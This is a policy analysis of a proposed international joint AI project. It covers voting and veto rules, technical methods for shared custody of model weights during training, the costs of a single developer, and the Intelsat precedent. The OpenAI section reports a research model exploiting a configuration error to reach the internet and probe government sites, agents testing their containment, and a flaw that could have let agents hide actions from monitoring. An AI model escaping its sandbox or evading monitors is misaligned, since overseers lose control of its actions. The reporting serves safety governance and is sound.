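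Intelsat's formula would be a sturdier voting rule. It set the threshold for important decisions at the largest member's votes plus a fixed number of points, so the United States could never pass one alone, however many shares remained unsold. Under MacAskill's share allocation, if only the founders voted and the eight smaller ones held equal shares, the United States would need seven of them to gain 12.5 extra points. It would need five to gain the lower figure of 8.5, making six of the nine founders in all.

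### Who may start a training run

Starting a training run is not on MacAskill's list of major decisions. As written, the draft requires only a simple majority for it, so the United States could start a run even if every other member objected. The list begins with the word "include", so an ally could argue that such an important decision belongs on it. But the draft has no rule for settling that argument, and the United States would win an ordinary vote on it.

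A member needs the project's approval for any outside training run above 10^27 FLOP, and this approval is not on the list either. The United States could therefore approve an American company's run and refuse a German one, though the project would still have to check that the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Enforcement is a major decision, so the United States could veto any penalty against itself.

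The allies' main control over training comes from a separate clause, which requires the project to follow a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules that tie further development to safeguards. Members must agree on this policy by a supermajority of votes. A strict policy could, for instance, forbid any training run four times larger than the last until the new model's data centre had passed a security inspection. It could also require six founders to approve each such run.

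This hold is weaker than it looks, because the United States might be able to adopt a lax policy by itself if few outside governments had bought shares. It could also block any later tightening, since the other members cannot reach two-thirds without it. The eight smaller founders could not prevent a loosening on their own, because they have only 15% of all equity, or about 22% of the vote if only founders vote. The draft also leaves unclear whether training would have to wait until the members agreed on a policy.

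Some of this is deliberate, because Forethought expects that limiting the other countries' influence will make the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic. In its paper on AGI and world government, Forethought also argues for fixed voting power rather than equal votes for every country or person. Neither argument explains why the few protected decisions should include deployment but not training.

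### Vetoing a finished model

A government that can veto deployment but not training could have to vote on a model that already exists. In a hypothetical case under the count of founders, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands believe the next successor would be too dangerous, but the United States starts the run in January with its own votes. By the end of April the model is finished and scores 188, and the four allies refuse to deploy it.

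If the members veto a model after it is trained, customers cannot use it, but thieves can still try to steal it. The developer's staff may also be using it for research, since the draft treaty does not define deployment. The members have already paid for the model, and its supporters will argue that leaving it idle is a waste. Half of the project's chips are in the United States. The more capable the model, the more a government would gain by breaking the agreement and the less its allies could do about it, so a late veto is least dependable for the most capable models.

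A vote in April does have the advantage of better evidence, because the allies could test the model itself, while in January they would have only forecasts. With a veto only in January, they would have to refuse some runs that would have been harmless or approve some that would turn out to be harmful. They would do best to have a vote in both months.

American lawmakers have mostly concentrated on approval before release. A draft by Senate negotiators would let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The bill from Sanders and Casar would require permission earlier. Companies would need a permit to work on "advanced" AI, and a new department could adjust the definition as the technology changed (Wilkins 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government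 Permission to Train AI Models*). The department might need time to write its rules. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) predicts that legal constraints on agency rulemaking will be the largest obstacle to approval regulation in the United States.

MacAskill's scheme could give the allies an earlier veto if its list of major decisions included starting any training run above an agreed size. Intelsat is a precedent. Its members needed allied votes to choose the type of satellite, approve the main budgets, place contracts and arrange launches, all before a satellite was in orbit. The United States accepted this even though it had the technology and money to build the system alone.

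The United States may be less willing to accept reduced influence over AI than it was with Intelsat. According to the Forethought paper on Intelsat, it wanted control over the important early decisions and would accept less influence afterwards. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped its share of the votes at 40%. Under MacAskill's draft, there would also be a permanent agreement, within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If the members take that long, they may already have trained the successors that mattered.

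A smaller change, limiting each developer contract to one training run, might be easier to negotiate. The choice of developer is already a major decision, so every new run would then need a two-thirds vote, and the consent of six founders if the treaty included that rule. The United States would not have to agree explicitly to a new veto, though its negotiators would certainly notice that the change could have the same effect.

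Funding by stages would also bring the vote forward, because members could release money for each phase only after seeing the results of the last. Intelsat started with an estimate of $200 million, and its members had to hold a special conference before raising the total above $300 million. But no member had to pay more than its share of the original estimate. If one declined to pay more, the others could pay in its place and take over some of its votes.

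Withholding money is therefore a weak way to stop a training run when one member is very rich. If a run cost a trillion dollars, the eight smaller founders would owe $150 billion of it. The United States might cover that sum, or the project could sell more shares to companies, which have no vote and presumably want a product. Under Intelsat's rule, the founders who refused to pay would then have less influence over the next run. Staged payments would still make it easier to stop, since less money would be at stake at each vote.

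Independent evaluators could provide better evidence for an early vote. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the people who estimate the danger from those who manage it. The estimators would assess the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint and forecast it several steps ahead. Hashim and colleagues report a more modest requirement from the White House, which has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

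Evaluators have no vote, but the rules could forbid members to vote before receiving an evaluation. That would give the project a strong reason to provide what the evaluators asked for, and governments a strong reason to influence them. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the expert board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, but admits that the two overlap. In a joint project, a state that feared for its own AI companies could present a commercial objection as a safety concern. This would be harder to do if the evaluators gave their reasons to all nine members.

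If the allies can't get an early veto, they could attach conditions to the late one. Lawfare describes a licence that a company would need only to deploy a model, but the decision to grant it would depend on how safely and securely the company had trained the model. A company that hoped to sell its model would then have to follow the rules from the first day of training, although nobody could forbid the training run. The threat of being refused a licence works on a developer that needs customers, but it would do much less to restrain a government that wanted the model for its own researchers or armed forces.

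## Keeping control shared while a model is being trained

A vote to stop a training run works only if the developer cannot continue without the other holders. Encryption gives the other holders that power over a finished model, because the weights no longer change and the states need to encrypt them only once. During training, the software has to read and change the weights at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) counts about 235,000 steps for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. If the chips work on unencrypted numbers, whoever runs the data centre can copy the unfinished model after any step.

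The holders need secrecy, so that nobody can take the weights, and a veto, so that nobody can train them further alone. Most available methods provide one of these better than the other.

### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A data centre could multiply an encrypted 3 by an encrypted 5 and get an encrypted 15 without learning any of the three numbers. The nine states could encrypt the starting weights, leave all the work to one data centre and decrypt the result together. This would keep the weights secret and give the states a veto over using the trained model, but the data centre could continue training without their consent.

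Secure multiparty computation splits each number into shares held by different parties. If a weight is 7, one party might hold 52 and the other −45. If the parties choose the shares at random in the right way, neither share reveals anything about the 7. To add two weights, each party adds its own shares. To multiply them, the parties have to exchange messages. Training requires multiplication, so no party can train the model alone, and each can stop the training by refusing to take part.

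The drawback is the extra computation. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018), by a group mostly from DeepMind, put the overhead for each multiplication at over 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption and over 24 times for multiparty computation. It concluded that neither could train a large network.

Both methods have improved, but researchers still test them on very small tasks. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, trained a network of about 7,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits under homomorphic encryption. Ten passes over 4,800 images took 49 minutes on a graphics chip, and the network performed almost exactly as well as an unencrypted version. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FELID*, needed 650 seconds to fine-tune a two-layer language model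 on a batch of 16 examples, eight times faster than the best earlier system.

For a model of 1.7 billion weights, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Mixology*, estimate 4,455 seconds per training example on one Nvidia H200 chip. The rule of thumb for training FLOP gives the unencrypted cost of an example with 512 tokens:

6 × (1.7 × 10^9) × 512 ≈ 5.2 × 10^12 FLOP

At the rate used in earlier examples, one chip does that in 0.013 seconds, so encryption would slow training about 340,000-fold. This is far larger than the 2018 figure because it covers all of training instead of single multiplications. It is a rough estimate, since Chen and colleagues scaled it up from a measurement on a two-layer model. If the eightfold speedup of Zhang and colleagues carried over, the slowdown would still be about 40,000-fold, and the 87-day run in the earlier permit example would take more than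 9,000 years.

Multiparty computation is also slow. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used it to train an adapter, a small set of added weights, for a language model with about 355 million weights. Training took 150 steps on batches of 32 short sentences, about 80,000 tokens in all. An ordinary chip could do the arithmetic in under a second, but the two parties needed 2.5 hours, and each handled 3.9 terabytes of traffic. Over a slower link, such as one that might join distant sites, the same job took 27.7 hours. An earlier system that fine-tuned all the weights needed 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes.

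Xie and colleagues also assume that both parties follow the protocol and that a third party colluding with neither of them supplies random numbers in advance. Governments that distrust one another could hardly rely on either assumption.

### Splitting a model between two parties

Martic and colleagues propose something much cheaper, which is to give each party different layers of the model and let both compute with ordinary numbers. Take a model with only two weights, whose output is the input times the first weight times the second. Japan holds the first weight, which is 2, and Germany holds the second, which is 3. For an input of 1, the right output is 5. One training step then goes as follows:

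1. Japan multiplies the input by its weight and sends the result, 2, to Germany.
2. Germany multiplies 2 by its own weight and gets 6, which is 1 too high.
3. Germany works out the correction for its own weight, which is the error times the number it received: 1 × 2 = 2.
4. Germany multiplies the error by its weight, 1 × 3 = 3, and sends this to Japan.
5. Japan multiplies 3 by the input to get the correction for its own weight, which is 3.

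Each party then subtracts a tenth of its correction from its weight. Japan's weight becomes 1.7 and Germany's 2.8, so the model's output is now 4.76, much closer to 5.

The first two steps are the forward pass, in which Germany can do nothing until Japan sends its result. The remaining steps are the backward pass, in which Japan needs a number that depends on Germany's weight before it can correct its own. If either country refuses to take part, training stops. Neither can use the finished model alone, because using it also requires a forward pass.

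Splitting gives each party a firm veto but much weaker secrecy. In the example, Germany could work out Japan's weight if it knew that the input was 1. Real layers have millions of weights, which are harder to work out, but an exchange can still give away a lot. In Xie and colleagues' attack on an earlier protocol, one party saw the intermediate numbers for a single batch of 32 examples and used them to build a copy of the other party's adapter. The copy gave the same answer as the original on 99.2% of test inputs. That adapter was a small addition to a public model, so copying whole missing layers would presumably take more work.

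### The cost of rebuilding the missing part

A party that cannot work out the missing weights can try to train replacements. Martic and colleagues call this model completion and define its hardness as

hardness = cost of retraining to the original performance / cost of the original training

where the retraining uses the cheapest method available. The hardness cannot exceed 1, because the party can always start again from scratch. At a hardness of 0.1, a party missing one part of a model that cost $1 billion to train could rebuild it for about $100 million, which any of the nine governments could afford. If the original took 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the retraining would take 3 × 10^26. That is below the 10^27 limit in MacAskill's draft treaty, so the party would not even need a permit.

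To measure hardness, the researchers trained a network, reset one part of it (usually a layer) to random values, and counted the steps needed to restore its performance. They used two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, and three reinforcement learning systems. Two of these, A3C and Rainbow, played Atari games, and the third, IMPALA, learned 28 levels of a three-dimensional game world.

Both image classifiers needed about 40% of the original training to recover fully. Partial recovery often took much less training, especially for ResNet50, and a government might settle for a slightly worse model that it controlled alone. The number of weights in the missing part hardly affected how hard recovery was. When the researchers varied AlexNet's total number of weights about tenfold by changing the width of its layers, the difficulty stayed roughly the same.

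The game-playing systems were harder to complete because a system with a missing layer plays badly and no longer produces the good games it would learn from. Rainbow keeps a record of its last million moves, and retraining became much easier when the researchers left that record intact. Developers of current language models also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so a state that kept the model's successful practice attempts might be able to rebuild a missing part more easily.

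All these figures are upper bounds on hardness, because Martic and colleagues tried only four ways of retraining and a determined party might find a better one. That party could also use the numbers its partner had sent during training, which the experiments left out. But the experiments assumed that the attacker had all the training data, and a party without it would face a harder task. None of the networks tested resembles a frontier language model, so 40% is a poor guide to how much retraining a government would have to do now.

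Splitting the model protects it even less if any six of nine states can act together. The designers would have to cut the model into 126 parts, one for each possible group of five states, and give each part to the four states outside that group. Any six states would then have every part between them, but any five would lack exactly one. Five conspirators might therefore be missing only a single layer, which is close to what the researchers tested. They found small layers about as hard to replace as large ones, which is somewhat reassuring.

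The protection also fades with time. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a newcomer could train an equal model from scratch for $400 million after about six months and $100 million after about fifteen. By then a party would have little reason to rebuild the missing part.

### Runs in which no participant holds every weight

Since 2025, two companies have trained much larger split models over the internet. Each machine holds one stage, a block of consecutive layers, and passes its results to a machine with the next. The FLOP figures here come from the rule of thumb:

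| Run | Date | Weights | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 531.8 billion | 2.7 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 |

The company Pluralis Research organised all of these except Orion-100B, and the token counts for its runs come from Pluralis' *What is Agora?* For Pluralis-8B, outside contributors supplied 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and the company added a few more. The run lasted 40 days and processed 63% as many tokens as a central cluster would have with the same computing power, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. They write that no single party possesses the full weights. However,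 their diagram shows the company's own services saving checkpoints, so Pluralis could perhaps have put the model together.

Orion-100B had far more weights but received very little training. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the company Macrocosmos divided the model into 16 stages on 48 chips in five American data centres and stopped training after about two days to save money. Training ran at roughly 65% of the speed of chips in one place. Macrocosmos left the inclusion of untrusted participants for later work, so the run is evidence that splitting a model works at this size, but not that it keeps anyone from taking the weights.

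The 87-day run would need about 110,000 times as much computation as Pluralis-8B. Epoch AI thinks internet training is technically feasible at frontier scale but doubts that volunteers will gather enough chips this decade. States already have access to large data centres, so this limit matters less to them. Machines training a larger model together also spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data, because doubling the width of the model's layers doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation. Nobody has yet shown that nine states could match the 63% efficiency of Pluralis-8B, but if they did, the 87-day run would take about 138 days.

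When volunteers come and go, a thief can leave and rejoin under new names until they have held every stage. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, defend against this by regularly changing neighbouring stages in ways that cancel out. In the two-weight model, Japan could multiply its 1.7 by 5 and Germany could divide its 2.8 by 5, making the weights 8.5 and 0.56 but leaving the output at 4.76. A thief who took 1.7 before the change and 0.56 after it would have a model that outputs 0.95.

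Real models need random matrices in place of the 5. In tests, the changes added 1.6% to training time. When Long and colleagues joined mismatched parts of a model with a billion weights, repairing it took at least 60% of the computation needed to train from scratch, though a better attack than those they tried might take less. They trained only GPT-2 models, simulated the participants on a single machine and assumed that most participants are honest. Nine known governments, each holding a fixed part, would need this defence less.

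Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method also rules out some safety evaluations. If nobody can assemble the weights, inspectors cannot examine them for signs of hidden behaviour. The joint body could still test the model's answers, as long as every part holder cooperated.

### Secure hardware and shared switches

Secure hardware keeps the weights in a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read, and encrypts them as they move between chips. It also produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, which is called attestation. The nine states could examine a training program together and release their parts of the key only to machines whose attestation shows they are running it. If that program stopped at each checkpoint until six states signed, the states could block further training as well as keep the weights secret.

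Confidential computing slows training far less than cryptography does. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared training with and without this protection, using models of about 40 billion weights on eight chips. The protection slowed training by 10 to 13% in most cases and by 24% in one set-up that used lower-precision numbers. At 10 to 13%, the 87-day run would take 96 to 98 days.

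However, they tested only one machine, and a frontier run needs many thousands. With the protection on, chips in different machines can't send data to one another directly, which could slow a large run much more. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, and they measured its speed but not its security.

Security is the harder problem for governments. A state that hosts the data centre can open the machines and probe the chips for as long as it likes. The other eight states would have to trust the host not to do this, and also trust Intel and Nvidia, the manufacturers that vouch for the hardware. Both companies are American, and MacAskill's scheme uses encryption to protect the model from the United States. Even so, secure hardware is the only one of these methods that looks affordable for a frontier training run soon.

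Jointly held switches, like the foreign keys that Bostrom suggests for American data centres, are simpler. If the chips needed fresh permission every day of the 87-day run, each permission would cover about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Training would run at almost full speed while enough keyholders supported it, and would stop within a day if their number fell below the requirement.

A switch alone provides a veto but does not keep the weights secret. The host could copy the weights at any point in the run and continue training elsewhere on chips that have no switch. It might also find a way around the switch, since the switch is in the host's own building. The states could combine the two methods, so that the weights stay encrypted outside the protected area and the chips stop if they do not receive permission to continue. The host would then have to defeat both to train the model alone.

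### Methods, data and staff

A member that wants a better model may not need the shared weights if it knows how the project made them. The methods described above do little to hide that knowledge. Mihara encrypts the weights and the training data but leaves the network's design and training settings public. Long and colleagues see this kind of openness as an advantage, because people can publish a model's design, data and code while its weights stay out of reach. But it is a serious gap for a joint project that wants to prevent successors from being built outside it.

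Secure hardware could hide the training program from the operator of a data centre, but not from the people who write it. A researcher who leaves knows which mixtures of data worked, which settings made a run fail and how to design practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Much of this knowledge comes from small experiments. Before Orion-100B, Macrocosmos ran about 750 of them on models with 1.5 to 21 billion weights. Cruz writes that researchers can use small models to solve many of the technical problems of training very large ones. Custody of the main model would not cover such experiments, and most would be far too small to need a permit.

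Someone could also take a copy of the training data. At four bytes per token, 17 trillion tokens occupy 68 terabytes, which fits on a few large drives. Splitting the model does not hide the data from everyone, because whoever holds the first layers has to handle the model's inputs.

Leaked methods can be worth more than a leaked part of the model. Suppose the project's algorithms are a year ahead of those outside, and algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year. An outsider would then need 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP to match a model the project trained with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. With the project's methods, the outsider would need only 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

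The project could slow leaks by letting each team see only part of the work, restricting what staff may do after they leave and keeping its code on secure machines. But a member government could still recall its own researchers and ask them what they knew. Researchers who cannot compare results would also have trouble finding mistakes.

Custody of the weights cannot replace rules on outside training, or the inspections needed to detect runs that break them. In MacAskill's scheme, half of the project's computing would be in the United States. Suppose the project had a million chips and the United States seized its half. Even if the encryption kept the United States from recovering any of the weights, it would still have many of the researchers and their methods. With 500,000 chips, it could repeat the 3 × 10^27 FLOP run from scratch in about 174 days.

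## What a single joint developer costs in speed and innovation

Secure hardware would add about ten days to the 87-day run in the earlier example, and a review beforehand could add another 60. Under a permit system, other companies would keep working while one applicant waited, but if a single joint developer does all the frontier work, that work stops for every member whenever the developer waits. States considering a monopoly need to know roughly how much progress they would give up, and whether outsiders could overtake them in the meantime.

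### Where the costs come from

A monopoly could cost its members progress through slower decisions, fewer technical approaches, weaker pressure to improve, and a lead lost to outsiders.

Decisions would be slower mainly because several governments would take part in them. Replacing one model with the next can involve seven decisions. If each held up the work for 13 days, each successor would be delayed by three months. In his Forethought paper, MacAskill lists bureaucracy as a drawback of an international project compared with an American government one. He worries that competitors could get ahead and that incompetent management could end in an AI takeover, so he does not assume that a slow institution would be careful.

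Trying fewer approaches is a cost of centralisation, and an American government monopoly would bear it too. MacAskill lists reduced innovation only in his comparison with private companies. Suppose five laboratories each pursue a different idea, and each idea has a 10% chance of bringing a major advance within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

A joint developer that backed only one of these ideas would have a 10% chance of success. It could get back to 41% by assigning all five to internal teams, but the same managers would choose every team's project, and an idea they disliked would get no chips. The leading companies already use broadly similar methods, so the real loss is probably smaller than in this example.

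Reasoning models give a rough idea of how far a developer can fall behind by missing one advance. At the rates of progress Epoch AI measured before and after these models arrived, a developer that kept to the old method for a year would have ended up about 8 ECI points behind one that switched. At the current pace, that is nearly seven months of progress, which is the average American lead over China. In practice, rivals saw OpenAI's first reasoning model and copied the idea. A joint developer could do the same with an outsider's public model, but it might learn too late about a method the outsider kept secret.

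The pressure to improve is easiest to see in prices. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Neon scored only one point higher on the tester's index than Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Carbon, but it cost $6.44 per task instead of $7.76 and took about 21 minutes instead of 36. The saving came entirely from lower prices per token, since Neon used about 15% more tokens per task. As a coding agent, it scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 at less than half the cost. A sole developer could have kept the old price, but Google had to give customers a reason to switch.

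A company can make several products from one pretrained model, so four releases in seven weeks need not have required four large training runs. The releases show how quickly a competitive company brings products to market, which is only loosely related to how quickly its research advances. But a joint body that took 60 days to review each release would still have been reviewing the first when the fourth came out.

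Less pressure to improve also means less pressure to take risks, which is a large part of what MacAskill wants from a monopoly. If everyone slowed down together, members would get better products later but would not fall behind anyone. Losing a lead is a separate cost that depends on what outsiders do.

### Pooled chips, money and staff

Against these costs, a joint developer can avoid a good deal of duplicated work. Suppose five companies each spend 10^26 FLOP on similar models. A joint developer could put the same computation into one run five times as large. With unchanged algorithms, the formula of Ho and colleagues gives a gain of

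0.168 × ln 5 ≈ 0.27

units of capability, or about 6 ECI points. That is a little over five months of progress at the frontier. The companies also repeat one another's failed experiments, since they keep most results secret, and a joint developer would need to make each mistake only once. It could not put all their chips into training, however, because their customers would still need somebody to run models for them.

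Governments can also remove obstacles that companies cannot. MacAskill suggests that they promise to buy very large numbers of chips at a future date, so that Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC can expand with less risk. Governments could also commission power plants, waive environmental restrictions or override zoning rules for data centres. These measures would speed up a joint developer, though governments could take most of them to help private companies too.

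The effect on talent is harder to predict. MacAskill expects foreign researchers to be more willing to help if their own countries share control, and thinks an international project would attract top American researchers who might refuse to work for a national one. He also hopes these researchers would accept burdensome security rules. But some might prefer a company with fewer rules or an outside developer that paid more, and a monopoly would leave them no other frontier laboratory inside the member states.

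A joint developer might also improve security, because its members could concentrate their best protection on a few sites. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. But MacAskill points out that more participants could make secrets harder to keep.

### How long a lead lasts

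A simple model helps to weigh the delays against the gains. Let L be the joint developer's lead at the start, measured in months of the outsiders' progress, and let r be its pace relative to theirs. After t months the outsiders have made t months of progress and the joint developer has made r × t, so

lead after t months = L − (1 − r) × t

If r is below 1, the lead runs out after

L / (1 − r) months

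If the joint developer starts with the average American lead over China, L is 7 months. If it normally works as fast as the outsiders but loses three months a year to approvals, r is 9/12, or 0.75. The lead then lasts 7 / 0.25 = 28 months. If the project began in December 2026, the outsiders would catch up in April 2029.

Pooling resources can change this result. If it made the joint developer a third faster whenever it was free to work, r would be 4/3 × 0.75 = 1, and the lead would stay at seven months. If it made the developer 50% faster, r would be 1.125, and the lead would grow by a month and a half each year.

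But a larger budget does not necessarily raise r. If every joint run used ten times as much computation as the outsiders' runs, the joint model would be about eight months further ahead, by the earlier estimate. This adds to L once and leaves r unchanged. With L = 15 and r = 0.75, the lead lasts 60 months instead of 28. To make up for three months of delay every year through computation alone, the joint developer would have to gain another 3.5 ECI points on the outsiders each year. Its advantage in computation would have to grow about 2.4-fold a year, and would exceed 80-fold after five years. Very few budgets could sustain that, so a lasting gain would have to come from faster research.

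Members could also raise r by slowing the outsiders. MacAskill suggests that allied suppliers might sell sufficiently advanced chips only to the joint project. If this halved the outsiders' pace while the joint developer worked at three-quarters of its old pace, r would be 1.5.

A deliberate pause and a slow committee both use up the joint developer's lead over outsiders. Suppose the developer starts seven months ahead and loses three months a year to delays for two years, at which point AI systems begin to improve AI. It now has a one-month lead, so a two-month pause would let the outsiders pass it. Without the delays, it could have paused for six months and still been a month ahead. But if reviewers spend a three-month review finding and correcting dangerous behaviour, members get some of the safety for which they wanted the lead.

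The model assumes a constant pace on both sides. If AI systems took over much of the research, the developer with the best model might speed up first, and a joint developer that was still ahead could extend its lead despite its delays. A month of delay at that point would mean far more lost capability than a month of delay today. Theft would also change the calculation, because outsiders who stole the weights would catch up at once, whatever the value of r.

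### Who is left outside

The seven months are a lead over China, so they are a margin of safety only if China stays outside. If China joined, the relevant lead would be over the next developer in line. Scher and colleagues guessed that such a developer would need a couple of years to catch up if both countries stopped. Using that guess, the table shows how long different leads would last if the joint developer otherwise kept pace with the outsiders:

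| Joint developer | Starting lead | One month of delay a year | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led, China outside, recent gap | 5 months | 60 months | 20 months | 10 months |
| US-led, China outside, average gap | 7 months | 84 months | 28 months | 14 months |
| The same, with ten times the outsiders' computation | 15 months | 180 months | 60 months | 30 months |
| United States and China both inside | 24 months | 288 months | 96 months | 48 months |

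A project that included China would probably make decisions more slowly, since the two governments would have more to disagree about. But even if it lost six months a year to delays, its lead would last four years, longer than the lead of a US-led project that lost three months a year. By this measure, including the strongest rival matters more than avoiding delays.

The last row of the table is the least certain. Outsiders could train China's open-weight models further instead of starting from scratch. A member could also leave the project. If China or the United States left with the project's methods and staff, the project's lead over that country would initially be close to zero, despite its lead of a couple of years over everyone else.

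A laboratory of middle powers, without the United States or China, would start behind, so L would be negative. If it started eight months behind and fell another three months behind each year, it would be 14 months behind after two years. It would need r above 1 just to catch up, so approval delays would hurt it even more than they would hurt a monopoly.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

The best recent evidence about what a developer loses by stopping comes from OpenAI, which twice halted the training of its most capable models in 2026. The first halt followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. It wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring also permanently adds roughly 20% to the computation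 OpenAI uses to run the models it monitors.

The second halt came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided to pause a few hours after a company disclosure on September 25. Training resumed on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause would have lasted about six days. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives 11 days, so OpenAI may have stopped training before announcing it.

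OpenAI did not quantify the "real competitive cost" that Constantin reported, and it had a reason to stress that cost because it was arguing for limits on all its rivals. But seven weeks later, in mid-November, its GPT-6.2 Astra was again one of the two best models on both the ECI and the Artificial Analysis ranking.

The cost of the pause is also hard to separate from the cost of a failed model. On September 28, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI might have held the model back even if training had never stopped.

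If a joint developer lost 25 days a year to pauses like these (14 in the summer and 11 in September) and otherwise kept up with outsiders, r would be about 0.93. A seven-month lead would then last roughly eight and a half years. This understates OpenAI's loss, because some work waited much longer than 25 days. Even so, a developer with a lead of several months seems able to take short technical pauses without soon losing that lead. OpenAI's rivals were only weeks behind, so the same pause was more dangerous for OpenAI than it would be for a monopoly.

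OpenAI also gained something in return for the lost time. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that the company then fixed. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses, and would have let attackers run their own code on affected systems.

These episodes are weaker evidence of how nine governments would behave, because a single company decided to stop, judged its own repairs and decided to restart. A joint institution could stop just as quickly if its staff may halt a run themselves, but restarting might need the agreement of six governments, which could reasonably ask for more proof than OpenAI required of itself. Reuters reported that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them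 could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs. Waiting for that check might have added weeks to the pause and made the restart safer.

A lead is also useful for pausing only if the members are willing to give up some of it. In September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. He said that others wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China, and that it would stay ahead. A joint project could lengthen its largest member's lead, and that member could then refuse to give up any of it.

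### Intelsat and its satellites

Intelsat is a useful precedent because its members owned one generation of satellites after another. The United States and its partners signed the first agreement in 1964, launched a satellite in 1965 and had worldwide coverage by 1969. The speed owed a lot to COMSAT, the private American company that managed the system for its first 15 years. Forethought notes in its study of Intelsat that COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed.

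Later satellites carried far more traffic. These are approximate capacities for four of the early series, counted in telephone circuits, each of which carries one two-way conversation:

| Series | First launch | Builder | Telephone circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat I | 1965 | Hughes | 240 |
| Intelsat III | 1968 | TRW | 1,500 |
| Intelsat IV | 1971 | Hughes | 4,000 |
| Intelsat V | 1980 | Ford Aerospace | 12,000 |

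Intelsat faced little competition, yet its capacity per satellite grew 50-fold in 15 years, or about 30% a year. So a joint owner with a near-monopoly can keep improving its product. This was partly because COMSAT had companies compete to build Intelsat's satellites, and different companies won different generations. A joint AI developer could likewise award each successor to a different laboratory. However, the losers would have to keep their researchers and some chips busy between contracts, and under a ban they could not do their own frontier training.

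Intelsat was much slower at settling its own governance than at engineering. Formal talks on the permanent agreement opened in February 1969, and the agreement took effect four years later, after three conferences and many committee meetings. Satellites kept reaching orbit during the talks because the interim rules stayed in force. Spending four years negotiating a replacement for an AI treaty would do little harm if training could continue under the old rules. If training had to stop, developers outside the project would gain four years on it.

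The members also limited rival systems. The interim arrangements did not allow regional ones. European governments considered threatening to build a competitor, but realised that their technology was not good enough. In the permanent agreement, members kept the language of a single global system but added a procedure for setting up separate ones. A member that wanted its own international satellites had to consult the others, partly to avoid serious economic harm to Intelsat. The Soviet Union, which had never joined, launched the Intersputnik system in 1971, but it stayed small.

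Intelsat kept its near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Domestic systems began to compete with it in the 1970s, and regional ones, such as Europe's EUTELSAT and the Arab states' ArabSat, followed in the 1980s. The United States, which had done most to create Intelsat, then helped to end its special position. In 1984 President Reagan declared that separate international satellite systems were in the American national interest, and in 1988 PanAmSat launched the first private one. That same year a group of telephone companies opened the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, which could carry about 40,000 calls at once. During the 1990s, fibre took over the telephone traffic between fixed points that had been Intelsat's main business.

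Fibre-optic cable is a good example of what a single developer can miss by trying few approaches. Intelsat improved its satellites steadily, but as an organisation of satellite owners it had little reason to develop a cable that would replace them. A joint AI developer might likewise be good at improving language models but slow to notice a different method. Members could reduce this risk by paying for research outside the main programme, on models too small to be a threat.

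Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, which suggests that the monopoly had kept them higher than necessary. Because Intelsat's rules forbade charging different customers different prices, poor countries got the cuts as well. Rich members lost interest in an organisation that had to share its savings this way. The end of the Cold War also removed America's original motive for supporting Intelsat, to win influence in developing countries. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

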